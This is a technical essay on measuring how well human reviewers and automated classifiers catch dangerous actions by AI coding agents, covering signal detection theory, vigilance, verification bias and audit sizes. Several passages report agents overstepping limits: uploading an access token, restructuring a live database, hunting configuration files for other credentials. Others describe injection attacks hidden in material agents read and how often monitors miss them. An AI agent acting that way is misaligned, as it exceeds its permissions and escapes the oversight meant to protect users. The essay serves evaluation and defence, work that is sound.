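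Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people become stricter during a watch but do not lose sensitivity. In their experiment, published in 1965, people watched a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds, said whether each flash was brighter than usual and rated how sure they were. Their sensitivity (d′) did not fall during the watch. John Swets reviewed the following decade's studies and found that people consistently adopted a stricter criterion, which almost always explained at least part of the decline in detections.

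Jane Mackworth and Taylor, however, found in 1963 that d′ did fall, even when people had to choose between alternatives and so had no criterion to raise. Raja Parasuraman later suggested that the type of task explained the disagreement. He used confidence ratings to measure d′ and found that it fell only when signals came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard, for example to notice that a tone was slightly louder than usual. A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues found a more widespread decline, with sensitivity falling in most of 138 experimental conditions, by an average standardised effect of 0.71.

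Thomson and colleagues objected that many of these declines could be an artefact of easy tasks with almost no false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that a stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms. But false alarms already near zero can barely fall, so only the drop in hits is visible, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

Suppose a reviewer's hit rate falls from 90% in the first half of a test to 72% in the second, while the true false-alarm rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. The true d′ is 3.9 in both halves. If each half has 100 harmless cases, there will probably be no false alarms in either, and the log-linear correction will give both the same false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The measured d′ then drops from 3.9 to 3.2, although only the criterion has moved.

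To avoid this floor, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals and included animals without four legs as lures. In a comparison of only the targets and these lures, people still became stricter over time, but their sensitivity no longer declined. This shows that the artefact can occur, but it does not explain the results from forced choice. Fraulini and colleagues replied with theoretical and methodological objections, and Klein and Feltmate agree with Fraulini and colleagues that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older literature.

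A third explanation is that people's attention sometimes lapses. If the reviewer in the running example approves one command in three without reading it, the hit rate falls from 90% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 3.3%. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.1 instead of 2.9 and a *c* of 0.79 instead of 0.18. The reviewer would seem to have become less sensitive and stricter, even though they still judge the commands they read in the same way.

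Researchers can tell the three causes apart by using signals of many strengths and plotting the chance of a "yes" against strength, which gives an S-shaped *psychometric curve*. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and a stricter criterion moves it to the right. Lapses lower its top, because people then miss even the most obvious signals. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment that compared curves from early and late in a watch and found strong evidence of all three changes. But when other researchers applied the method to a large existing dataset that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, they found lapses instead.

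Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts but that it would be wrong to dismiss them all. The evidence for a stricter criterion is the most consistent across tasks, while the evidence for lower sensitivity depends heavily on the task. It is unclear how much of this applies to reviewing. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for signals that soon disappear, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A permission prompt also stays until the user answers it, so the user can't miss it by looking away for a moment but can still approve it without reading it.

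### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic published an experiment on this kind of reviewing in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several Claude Code plans. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

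The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the auto-mode classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic did not publish how often the testers rejected safe prompts, so nobody outside can calculate their d′. It does report that ordinary users reject 3% of permission prompts. Suppose the testers began at that rate as well. Their initial d′ would be 0.93, and the later fall in hits could have come about in at least three ways:

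| | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe prompts rejected | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, if testers only became stricter | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Late, if testers read fewer prompts | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |
| Late, if testers judged less well | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |

(*c* rises in the last row too, because the midpoint between the two curves moves as they come closer together.)

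Comparing the share of safe prompts that the same testers rejected early and late in their sessions would settle most of this. If the share stayed at 3%, they lost sensitivity. If it fell well below 1%, they became more reluctant to reject prompts or stopped reading them. Telling 0.5% from 0.9% would take a few thousand safe prompts. Planting commands that range from mildly risky to catastrophic would also help, because testers who have only become more reluctant should still block the catastrophic ones, while testers who are not reading will approve those too.

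Even that would not show why the testers changed. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester may have been tired, and may also have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing dozens of them and no dangerous ones. Either could lower the hit rate. An experiment could separate the two effects by planting dangerous commands at different rates in sessions of the same length. The early and late figures also come from different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. If fast clickers got through more prompts per session, they would be overrepresented among testers who had answered 50 or more.

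The comparison between the testers and the classifier is better supported. If the testers rejected 3% of safe prompts throughout, their overall d′ was 0.78, and a classifier with the same d′ would have to block 67% of safe commands to block 89% of the dangerous ones. Even if the testers rejected only one safe prompt in 1,000, an equally sensitive classifier would have to block 22% of safe commands to reach 89%. Anthropic's published false-alarm rate on real traffic is 0.4%. So the classifier was very probably better at recognising these particular commands, and not just more willing to block.

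This result does not show that developers miss 86% of the dangerous commands they meet at work. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose by approving a bad command, so people with their own files at stake may read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was testing its own product and has an interest in the result.

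The company also looked at real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and the figures exclude sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

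### What each remedy changes

Operators can plant known events among the real cases and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Many countries require airports to do this by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. Planted cases are also useful for measurement because their true labels are known. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. These bursts also raised false alarms, as a looser criterion would.

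Becker and colleagues spread the planted cases out. In their first experiment, 102 students searched among Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 planted Ts with feedback to 250 ordinary displays increased hits on the ordinary ones without increasing false alarms. The researchers interpreted this as a gain in sensitivity, but the false-alarm rate was below 2.2% in every condition, so a modest change in criterion would have been hard to see. A later eye-tracking experiment supports their interpretation. The planted cases raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%, mainly because people's eyes landed on the target more often. They did not look at more items, so they seem to have searched in better places.

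The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. When people searched for both Ts and Os but only one kind was planted, they got no better at finding the other. If the same holds for commands, a reviewer who sees planted branch deletions may become better at catching deletions but not data leaks.

Planting cases could shift a reviewer's criterion with fairly little extra reviewing. Suppose the operator adds 120 planted events to the 1,079 escalations in the running example, which raises the share of events in the queue from 7.4% to 16.7%. If the reviewer adjusts fully, *c* falls by ln(2.5)/2.93, or 0.31. The reviewer and the monitor together then catch about 76 real events instead of 72 and stop about 91 harmless commands instead of 50. Each additional hit takes roughly 34 extra reviews, compared with about 200 if the operator lowers the monitor's cut-off to reach 80 hits. The estimate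 is optimistic because people usually don't adjust fully.

Telling reviewers the truth about every case makes them stricter about what they escalate, because nearly every case is harmless. Occasional summaries of their performance may be better. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task in which d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. People who got feedback also became less strict over time than those who didn't.

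Shorter sessions and breaks counteract the vigilance decrement, whichever of its three causes is responsible, but they don't make events more common. In Anthropic's experiment, short sessions could at best have kept every tester at the early catch rate of 17%, so the testers would still have approved 83% of the dangerous commands.

A second reviewer can change both d′ and *c*. If the second reviewer reads every alarm that the first dismisses, as in the arrangement described earlier, and their errors are independent, the two together have a d′ of 3.6 and a *c* of −0.5 on the escalated commands. In practice, both reviewers see the same rare events and may become strict together. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed, since one study found that it reduced the low-prevalence effect and another found that it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found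 that planted cases were no better for sensitivity than a second screener. A second reviewer adds little when each reviewer catches few cases. Two independent testers, each with a hit rate of 13.6%, would together have caught 25% of the dangerous commands.

A person who rereads what a classifier has approved may add even less. The testers blocked 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15% of those that it blocked. People also tended to miss the commands that the classifier missed, and adding the testers' blocks to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

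Showing reviewers fewer prompts can make real events less rare and reduce fatigue, if the removed prompts are mostly harmless. The monitor in the running example makes events 74 times as common in the reviewer's queue, though it misses some. Claude Code users have been reducing their prompts in a cruder way. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let certain shell commands run without approval. These rules often cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Such a rule lets dangerous commands through along with safe ones, so the user sees fewer prompts, but each one is no more likely to be a real event.

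## Where true labels come from and what each source hides

The tables so far assume that somebody knows the truth about every case. A real operator has to collect *reference labels*, the verdicts that stand in for the truth, and usually gets them for only some of the cases. None of the four common sources gives all the rates:

| Source of labels | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Unnecessary share |
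|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up of escalated cases | No | Nearly, if events are rare | Yes |
| Complaints and incident logs | An upper limit, combined with follow-up | No | No |
| Planted or synthetic events | For events of that kind | No | No |
| Written scenarios | For those scenarios | For those scenarios | No |

### Follow-up, complaints and incident logs

In the running example, following up all 1,079 escalations reveals 80 events and 999 harmless cases, so the unnecessary share is 92.6%. It also gives the false-alarm rate almost exactly. An operator who assumes that all 98,921 silent cases are harmless gets 0.9998% instead of 1%. If the monitor had missed 1,000 events instead of 20, the follow-up would still find 80 events and 999 harmless cases, and the false-alarm rate would be 1.01%, but the hit rate would be 7.4% instead of 80%.

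Complaints and incident logs reveal some missed cases. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents went too far. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and in another, an agent tried to restructure a live database. The log also includes agents that met a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials. People are less likely to notice such a search than a broken database, because the search damages nothing. A log of this kind therefore probably overrepresents conspicuous failures.

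Suppose that complaints reveal 4 of the 20 misses in the running example. The operator then knows of 84 events, so the hit rate is at most 80/84, or 95%. To estimate the actual rate, the operator would need to know what share of misses lead to complaints, which can't be determined from the complaints alone. A rise in complaints is also hard to interpret, since misses may have become more common or easier to report.

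### Verification bias

Most complaints turn out to be about nothing. Suppose the operator investigates 204 silent cases in all and finds the 4 misses and 200 harmless cases:

| | Escalated, all labelled | Silent, labelled | Silent, no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Harmless cases | 999 | 200 | 98,701 |

An analyst who uses only the labelled cases gets a hit rate of 80/84, or 95%, and a false-alarm rate of 999/1,199, or 83%. The apparent d′ is 0.7 instead of 3.2, and *c* is −1.3 instead of 0.74. These figures make a good monitor that leans towards letting cases through look like a poor one that escalates nearly everything.

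*Verification bias* arises when the chance of getting a reference label depends on whether the system escalated the case. It is common in medicine, where doctors rarely order a biopsy after a normal screening test. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. In an earlier review of 145 studies, 26% had the bias without their authors recognising it.

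### The Begg–Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a simple correction in 1983. It uses the labelled cases to estimate how many events there are among the escalated cases and among the silent ones, and then applies those shares to all cases of each kind. Let *E* be the number of escalated cases and *S* the number of silent ones. Let *a* be the share of events among the labelled escalated cases and *b* the share among the labelled silent cases. Then

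hit rate = *Ea*/(*Ea* + *Sb*),

false-alarm rate = *E*(1 − *a*)/[*E*(1 − *a*) + *S*(1 − *b*)].

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use an invented cancer-screening programme with 500 patients. An imaging test is abnormal for 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy and 5 are found to have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the hit rate is 91% and the false-alarm rate is 42%. Correcting for the missing biopsies raises the estimated number of detected cancers from 50 to 67 and missed cancers from 5 to 50, which gives a hit rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. In a real study of a needle test for breast cancer, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the correction lowered the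 hit rate from 97% to 86% and hardly changed the false-alarm rate.

In the invented programme, the correction moves *c* from −0.56 to 0.59 but leaves d′ at about 1.5. Patients with the same test result have the same chance of a biopsy whether or not they have cancer, so the correction doesn't change the odds ratio. The odds of an abnormal image are 14 times as high for patients with cancer as for the rest, both before and after the correction. This ratio measures much the same thing as d′. Verification bias therefore mainly distorts the criterion when a case's chance of being labelled depends only on the decision.

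In the running example it distorts d′ as well, because labels also depend on the truth. A fifth of the misses got a label, compared with one in 495 of the harmless silent cases. The correction assumes that, among cases with the same decision, events and harmless cases have the same chance of a label, which statisticians call *missing at random*. Applying it anyway makes the estimated hit rate less accurate. Since 4 of the 204 labelled silent cases are events, the correction gives an estimate of about 1,940 events among all 98,921 silent cases, and a hit rate of 4%. The true hit rate is 80%, and the uncorrected estimate is 95%.

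An analyst can sometimes make the method work by grouping cases by whatever affected their chance of getting a label. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for patients whose biopsies depended on several screening tests. In the running example, the analyst could separate the 204 silent cases with a complaint from the 98,717 without one. But none of the 98,717 has a label, so no formula can give the share of events among them.

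The correction also becomes unreliable when there are few labelled misses, even if the missing-at-random assumption holds. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected hit rate was 57% with five missed cancers. It would have been 63% if one of those five patients had been healthy, 87% with only one missed cancer, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which the test had a true AUC of 0.75 and 10% got a reference label. The corrected AUC was right on average, but the middle 95% of its values ran from 0.58 to 0.86, about as wide a range as a study of 100 fully labelled patients would give.

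Rare events make this problem severe. If the operator in the running example chose the 204 silent cases at random, there would be a 96% chance that none of them was an event, and the corrected hit rate would be 100%. If one of them was an event, the correction would infer 485 misses and a hit rate of 14%. No possible result would come close to 80%. (Random audits can work, but they need far more cases or a better way of choosing them.)

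### When the decision hides the outcome

Searching a suspicious bag reveals what is in it, so an airport learns the truth about the bags it escalates. In other settings, acting on a suspicion prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that was exploring how machine learning could improve decisions on small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

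Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017. It affects any escalation that stops an action or changes what follows. Nobody finds out what a blocked command would have done. If OpenAI refers a user to the police and the user then harms nobody, the user may never have been dangerous, or the visit may have prevented an attack. Counting actual harm therefore misclassifies successful interventions as false alarms. The alternative is to ask a reviewer what would have happened, but the reviewer can be wrong.

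Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed comparing decision-makers on two quantities that remain visible: the share of cases they let through, and the share of all cases that they let through and that turned out badly. In the running example these are 98.9% and 0.02%. D’Amour explains a newer result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which shows how to combine the two in a randomised trial. False alarms equal escalations minus hits, and hits equal events minus misses. If the operator assigns cases at random to two systems, both get about the same number of events, so that number drops out of the comparison:

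difference in cost = (C_miss + C_FA) × difference in misses + C_FA × difference in escalations.

Suppose the running monitor reviews one group of 100,000 commands and produces 20 misses and 1,079 escalations. The same monitor, with its criterion lowered to 0, reviews another group of 100,000 and produces 6 misses and 5,748 escalations. If a miss is as bad as 95 false alarms, the 14 fewer misses are worth 14 × 96, or 1,344, against 4,669 extra escalations. The lower criterion is therefore worse by the equivalent of 3,325 false alarms, and the operator can work this out without knowing which escalations were right. However, the method requires that every miss is discovered. If only a fifth were, the benefit of the lower criterion would appear to be 269 instead of 1,344.

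A system that has not gone live is harder to judge. Suppose it would let through 400 of the 1,079 commands that the present monitor blocks, and would otherwise make the same decisions. It would avoid 400 false alarms if all of those commands are harmless, but add 400 misses, equivalent to 38,000 false alarms, if all of them are events. Blocked commands without reference labels can't narrow this range. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial of two live systems can, because each may let through cases that the other stops.

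### What flagged sessions can show

Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode covers only sessions that the company's safety pipeline flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The two percentages are the shares of flagged sessions that involved such harm, so they depend on the pipeline's hit rate and false-alarm rate as well as on the base rate of harm. If the pipeline's two rates were the same for manual-approval and auto-mode sessions, the odds of serious harm across all screened sessions, flagged or not, would be about 2.7 times as high under manual approval. That would be strong evidence for auto mode, at least among those accounts and setting aside that users chose their own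 mode.

If the pipeline treats the two kinds of session differently, however, the same percentages can arise without any difference in harm. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, 100 of them harmful, and the pipeline flagged 80 of those 100 in each. These numbers would produce Anthropic's result:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 80 | 80 |
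| Harmless sessions flagged | 1,190 | 3,253 |
| Share of flagged sessions that were harmful | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The pipeline might well flag more harmless sessions in auto mode. Anthropic says auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, and a longer session has more actions that could trigger a false alarm. The pipeline could also flag fewer harmless sessions in auto mode, in which case the true gap would be larger than the published one. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity, but the same pipeline selected the sessions at every level. Publishing the number of sessions and flags in each mode would show whether the pipeline flagged sessions in one mode more often. Measuring how many harmful sessions it missed would also require labels for some unflagged sessions.

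The comparison is weak evidence of how well the auto-mode classifier or the users detect dangerous commands. A dangerous command that either of them stopped did no harm, so the remaining harm depends on both how often the agent attempted something dangerous and how often they stopped it.

### Planted and synthetic cases

Planting events gets around the shortage of labels, because whoever plants a case knows its true label. But this measures the hit rate only for the kind of event planted, and it can't measure the false-alarm rate without harmless cases.

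Anthropic's auto-mode classifier missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions but 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals are about 9% to 30% for the real actions (9 misses) and about 4% to 7% for the synthetic leaks. The synthetic cases included attempts to send sensitive data to outside servers, often in disguised form. On real actions, the classifier usually erred by treating something the user had said as broader permission than it was, and that mistake may rarely be possible with a synthetic leak.

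A detector's overall miss rate is an average over the kinds of event it faces, weighted by how common each kind is. If 30% of the dangerous actions in real use were data leaks like the synthetic ones and the rest resembled the 52 real ones, the classifier would miss about 14%. If the two kinds were equally common, it would miss about 11%. A test designer can therefore change the miss rate considerably by choosing the mix, and an operator who wants to predict performance in real use has to estimate the mix there.

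The true miss rate on real actions is probably above 17%, because the 52 actions in the sample are all ones that somebody noticed, and the experiment with paid testers suggests that people and the classifier tend to overlook the same actions.

Anthropic also worked with the AI safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Apollo shared some of the attacks that had worked, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Anthropic did not report how the false-alarm rate changed, so the improvement could partly be a shift in the criterion. If the false-alarm rate had risen from the 0.4% measured earlier to about 0.9%, d′ would not have changed.

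There is some evidence that the revision did more than shift the criterion. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Lowering the threshold on the same scores would not lose any earlier hits, so the revision must have changed the scores of at least some attacks, unless the classifier's answers vary from run to run.

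Planted attacks can also fail to test the monitor when the agent already resists nearly all of them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. Even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing left to catch. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attacks on three Claude models succeeded. The same test is more informative about the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time without the reviewer and 5.8% with it, so the reviewer seems to have stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

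### Written scenarios

In a written scenario, the author decides both the contents of the case and the right answer. A set of scenarios can include harmless cases as well as events, so it can give both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. How the author words the cases and collects the answers can affect those rates as much as the system under test does.

In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions. The assistant had to choose one of four levels: stay at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see one within 24 to 48 hours (C) or go to the emergency department now (D).

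In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced the 51.6% to 33 errors in 64 answers, all to versions of four cases. Two cases described a severe asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The miss rate was 88% for asthma (28 of 32 answers) and 16% for ketoacidosis (5 of 32). The published figure is close to 50% because the test gave the two conditions equal weight.

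The researchers then put the 60 original cases to six other language models in four formats. These are the results for the same four emergencies:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated below D |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with exam-style instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | A single letter | 20.8% |

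In the last two rows the models read the same description of the case, but the miss rate more than halved when they had to answer with a letter. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had also sorted the free-text answers into the four levels. Every free-text answer that counted as a miss had been sorted into level C, although the advice was typically to see someone the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the model didn't know but the patient could have supplied in a real conversation, such as a blood sugar reading.

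The format doesn't always have this effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers by letter and in all 25 answers in free text, while two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored, because the models generated new answers for each format. Their results show that 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail in use, but they didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they can't conclude that it handles emergencies well.

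A test with several levels of urgency also has several thresholds. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), notes that ChatGPT Health overstated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases but did well on the two middle levels. A system that tends to avoid both ends of the scale would overstate non-urgent cases and understate emergencies, even if it ranked the cases in nearly the right order. These two error rates belong to different thresholds, A/B and C/D, so they can't be combined to calculate d′. For the emergency threshold, the false-alarm rate is the share of all non-emergencies that the system sends to the emergency department.

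Confidence ratings, which can be used to build ROC curves, could in principle show whether errors come from how cases are ranked or where the thresholds are set. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 written cases, but their confidence ratings were of little use because they reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 in which they underrated an emergency.

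### The same action with and without permission

Ji and colleagues also used written tasks in their independent test of auto mode. Their 128 prompts asked for routine work on computer systems and left unclear how many things the agent could change or how risky the change was. The classifier examined 160 of the resulting actions. It missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. This gives a *c* of 0.5 and a d′ of −0.06, which is negative because the classifier blocked harmless actions slightly more often than dangerous ones. The sample is small, but the 95% interval for d′ runs only from about −0.5 to 0.35 if each action counts as independent.

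Anthropic's own figures give a d′ of 3.6 for the same system, and both results can be right. Anthropic compared dangerous actions with ordinary traffic, most of which probably looks nothing like a mass deletion, so a classifier can do well by recognising destructive commands. In Ji and colleagues' test, the harmless actions came from the same kinds of task as the dangerous ones and differed in how much the user had meant to allow. The classifier may also have lacked information it needed, because it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

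A monitor's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on which harmless cases the test includes. As an extreme example, suppose a monitor blocks every deletion, whether or not the user authorised it. If deletions make up 90% of the harmful cases in a test and 5% of the harmless ones, the monitor has a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a d′ of 2.9. On pairs of deletions that differ only in whether the user authorised them, the same monitor would have a d′ of zero, because it would block both deletions in every pair.

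Matched pairs like these are the best test of whether a detector responds to the fact that makes a case an event. Only that fact differs within a pair, so the detector can't score well by picking up on the topic or the wording. Response bias doesn't help either, because a detector that blocks everything or nothing gets half the cases wrong. If the detector produces numerical scores, the tester can count how often the event scores higher than the harmless case in its pair, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold.

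The two cases in a pair must differ in a fact that changes the right answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues also wrote their medical cases in pairs, one with test results and measurements and one without, but the correct level of urgency usually stayed the same. Such pairs show how much a system relies on the measurements, and a system may reasonably change its answer when the evidence is weaker.

Jing and colleagues used matched contexts to compare two ways of asking the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, to review requests. Both versions stopped all 80 forbidden requests, so they would have scored the same on a test without permitted requests. But the first version let through 71 of the 80 permitted requests, and the second only 10. The second version often gave its answer in a form that the software couldn't read, which made the software block the request. It stopped 58 of the forbidden requests this way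 and only 22 by judging them to be forbidden.

Even a perfect score on matched cases may not carry over to other material. The guardrail GPT-OSS Safeguard and a larger Qwen model both judged all 160 matched requests correctly. Jing and colleagues then tested them on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control rules. The correct labels came from software that applies those rules. The Qwen model approved 1 of the 448 forbidden requests and refused 10 of the 767 permitted ones. Safeguard approved 12 forbidden requests and refused 174 permitted ones.

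A matched test may also understate how well a monitor does in use, because the cues the test removes can be informative there. If deletions make up 90% of events and 5% of harmless cases in the live stream, the monitor that blocks every deletion has a d′ of 2.9 there. But it will still block every deletion a user has authorised, and moving its threshold won't change that.

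## Estimating misses by auditing silent cases

In the running example, 20 of the 98,921 silent cases are misses, and the operator can find them only by labelling silent cases. An *audit sample* is a set of cases that the operator draws by a known random rule and labels to estimate error rates. Because the operator selects the cases at random, an audit avoids verification bias, but misses are so rare that the sample may not contain any. We assume for now that every label is correct.

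Suppose the operator labels 3,000 silent cases at random, almost three times as many cases as the monitor escalates. The sample contains 0.6 misses on average, and each one in the sample represents 33 among all the silent cases (98,921/3,000):

| Misses in the sample | Probability | Estimated misses | Estimated hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 34% | 33 | 71% |
| 2 | 10% | 66 | 55% |
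| 3 or more | 2% | 99 or more | 45% or less |

More than half the time, the operator finds no misses and might conclude that the monitor catches everything. None of the possible estimates is close to the true hit rate of 80%.

### The rule of three

A sample without misses still puts a limit on how many there can be. If a share *u* of the silent cases are misses, the chance that *n* random cases include none is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *u* at which this chance is only 5%:

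(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *u*) = −3.0 and *u* ≈ 3/*n*.

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *u*) ≈ −*u* for small *u*. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. With no misses in 3,000 labels, up to 0.1% of the silent cases, or 99 cases, could be misses. The operator knows of 80 hits, so the hit rate could be as low as 80/179, or 45%. If the sample contains one miss, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the lower bound on the hit rate falls to 34%.

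The rule also gives the audit size needed to support a claim. To show that the hit rate is at least 70%, the operator has to rule out more than 34 misses, which takes about 8,650 labels with no miss among them. But if the monitor catches 80% of events and misses 20, a sample of that size contains 1.7 misses on average and has only a 16% chance of containing none, so the monitor would usually fail this test.

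To give the monitor a reasonable chance of passing, the operator has to allow some misses in the sample and label far more cases. Suppose the operator labels half of the silent cases, about 49,500, and passes the monitor if that sample contains no more than 12 misses. A monitor with 20 misses among all the silent cases would pass 87% of the time, and one with 35 would pass only 4% of the time.

Spreading the work over time is more practical. If the operator audits 3,000 silent cases in each of ten such streams, the 30,000 labels should include about six misses. Finding exactly six would give an estimated hit rate of 80% and a lower bound of 67%. Combining the audits works only if the monitor and the mix of commands stay the same throughout. Updating the monitor halfway through would split the labels into two smaller audits.

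### Exact intervals

When an operator already has a set of known events, the question is how far the share of misses among them could differ from the true miss rate by chance. For *x* misses among *n* events, the exact 95% interval runs from *L* to *U*, where

P(*x* or more misses, if the miss rate is *L*) = 2.5%,

P(*x* or fewer misses, if the miss rate is *U*) = 2.5%.

The probabilities come from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of misses when each event has the same chance of being missed. With no misses, the upper limit is about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, because this interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

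Anthropic's miss rate of 17% on 52 real dangerous actions corresponds to nine misses, with an exact confidence interval of 8.2% to 30.3%. Estimating this rate to within five percentage points would take about 220 real dangerous actions. Anthropic says its set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. The company plans to expand the set. The interval accounts only for chance, not for dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

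The uncertainty carries over to d′ and *c*. At the two ends of the interval, the hit rate is 70% and 92%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, these hit rates give d′ values of 3.2 and 4.0, and *c* values of 1.07 and 0.63. If the true hit rate is lower than the estimate, the classifier is both less sensitive and more reluctant to block than it seems.

For larger samples there is a convenient formula. With *N*ₑ events, *N*ₕ harmless cases and φ for the height of the standard bell curve, the variance of d′ is approximately

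*h*(1 − *h*)/[*N*ₑ φ(z(*h*))²] + *f*(1 − *f*)/[*N*ₕ φ(z(*f*))²],

and the standard error of *c* is half that of d′. In Anthropic's test, the term for the 52 dangerous actions is about 15 times the term for the 10,000 ordinary ones, so collecting more ordinary actions would hardly help.

For the monitor in the running example, an audit of 3,000 silent cases that finds no misses shows only that d′ is at least 2.2 and *c* at most 1.23. The true values are 3.17 and 0.74. The audit puts no upper limit on d′, because a hit rate of 100% remains possible.

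### Dividing the silent cases into groups

Some silent cases are much more likely than others to be misses. A command that scored just below the cut-off is more suspicious than one that scored near the bottom, so auditing both at the same rate seems wasteful. In *stratified sampling*, the operator divides the silent cases into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate. If group *j* has *S*ⱼ cases, of which the operator labels *n*ⱼ and finds *m*ⱼ misses, the estimated total is

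*M̂* = Σ *S*ⱼ · *m*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ.

Let *g*ⱼ = *n*ⱼ/*S*ⱼ be the share of the group that the operator labels and *M*ⱼ the true number of misses in it. When misses are rare, the standard error of the estimate is about

√[Σ *M*ⱼ(1 − *g*ⱼ)/*g*ⱼ].

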